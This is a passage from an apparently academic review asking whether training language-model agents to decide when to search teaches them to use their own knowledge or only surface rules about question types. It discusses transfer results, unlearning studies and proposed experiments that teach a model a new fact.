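Developers of these methods say that training brings a model's actions into line with what it already knows about itself. This is plausible because untrained models often seem to have useful information that they don't act on. When Sun and colleagues used their probes to choose a short sentence to insert into a model's output, its decisions improved. If the information is already there, a modest reward might be enough to get the model to use it. One would then expect results like MetaRAG's, where searches fell with almost no loss of accuracy.

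A sceptic can reply that the model has only learned which kinds of question earn a reward for searching. These could include questions about recent events or obscure names, and questions that combine several facts. The model's stated belief could depend on the same features, so using it doesn't avoid the problem. Similarly, a person who has never studied chemistry can correctly say, without trying to remember the answer, that they can't answer a chemistry question.

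The two views make different predictions about new subjects. A rule about familiar kinds of question should work less well on unfamiliar ones, while a habit of consulting one's own knowledge should carry over. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 4,000 examples of decisions about tools. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 81% on the original test, but fell from 80% to 61% on a different test in which each request came with the description of a tool. Qian and colleagues' training carried over to school mathematics problems that were not part of it. After training, their Llama agent used an unnecessary tool on 38% of these problems, down from 66%. But on harder mathematics, which was part of the training, the rate hardly changed (from 35.6% to 35.2%).

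Qi and colleagues tested how well their larger model's uncertainty about a question predicted whether it could answer, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their training raised the average score from 59.5 to 60.2, while the three rival methods lowered it slightly. Nearly all the improvement came from TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions like those used in training. The score rose by 0.3 for mathematics and 0.1 for science. They also tested the trained agents on much harder research questions. MetaRAG searched 3.14 times per question, compared with 1.74 on the ordinary ones, but GiGPO's searches increased by about the same proportion.

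Even successful transfer to a new subject would not be conclusive, because a learned rule can be very general. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces the decision to call a tool to a single direction in the model's hidden states that works across tools, subjects and phrasings. A model could therefore judge requests in a new subject as it did in earlier ones, without consulting what it knows.

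Researchers could run a stricter test by giving two trained models identically worded questions and checking whether each searches mainly on the ones it can't answer. Cheng and colleagues' data would allow this comparison for untrained models, but none of the training studies described here made it. Qian and colleagues' agents would probably do badly on this test because they all learned from the same labels.

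### Teaching or removing a fact

The best test would change what one model knows while keeping the question the same. Researchers could invent an engineer, make two copies of a trained agent, and teach one copy where she was born and the other where she studied, using text that doesn't mention searching. They would then ask each copy both questions. If each copy answers what it was taught and searches for the other fact, neither the wording of the questions nor the familiarity of the engineer's name can explain the difference, because both are the same for the two copies. This would come close to what the screen does in the tube task.

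No published study seems to teach a model a particular fact and then measure whether it stops searching for it. The nearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training to make a model lose chosen information. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports that unlearned models did worse on the removed facts without tools, but recovered much of the lost information with them, scoring close to the original models with the same tools.

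These models evidently used tools to find the facts removed from them. But they may have searched no more than before, since a model that already searched for almost everything would recover those facts without detecting that they were gone. The relevant measure is the change in how often a model searches for the removed facts, compared with the change for similar facts it kept.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* proposes a second stage of training that penalizes a model for recovering the removed facts with tools, while preserving its normal use of tools for other facts. Such a model would not know the removed facts and would also have learned not to look them up, so its failure to search would not show whether it could tell that it didn't know them.

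*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) examines how often models call tools after unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B differed substantially, and the paper suggests that unlearning itself may change how a model uses tools. Giving the unlearned models tools also made them considerably less useful generally. A change in searching after unlearning could therefore come from this wider disruption rather than the missing fact. Teaching a model a new fact should disrupt it less than removing an old one, and Sun and colleagues' invented people and events would be suitable for teaching new facts.
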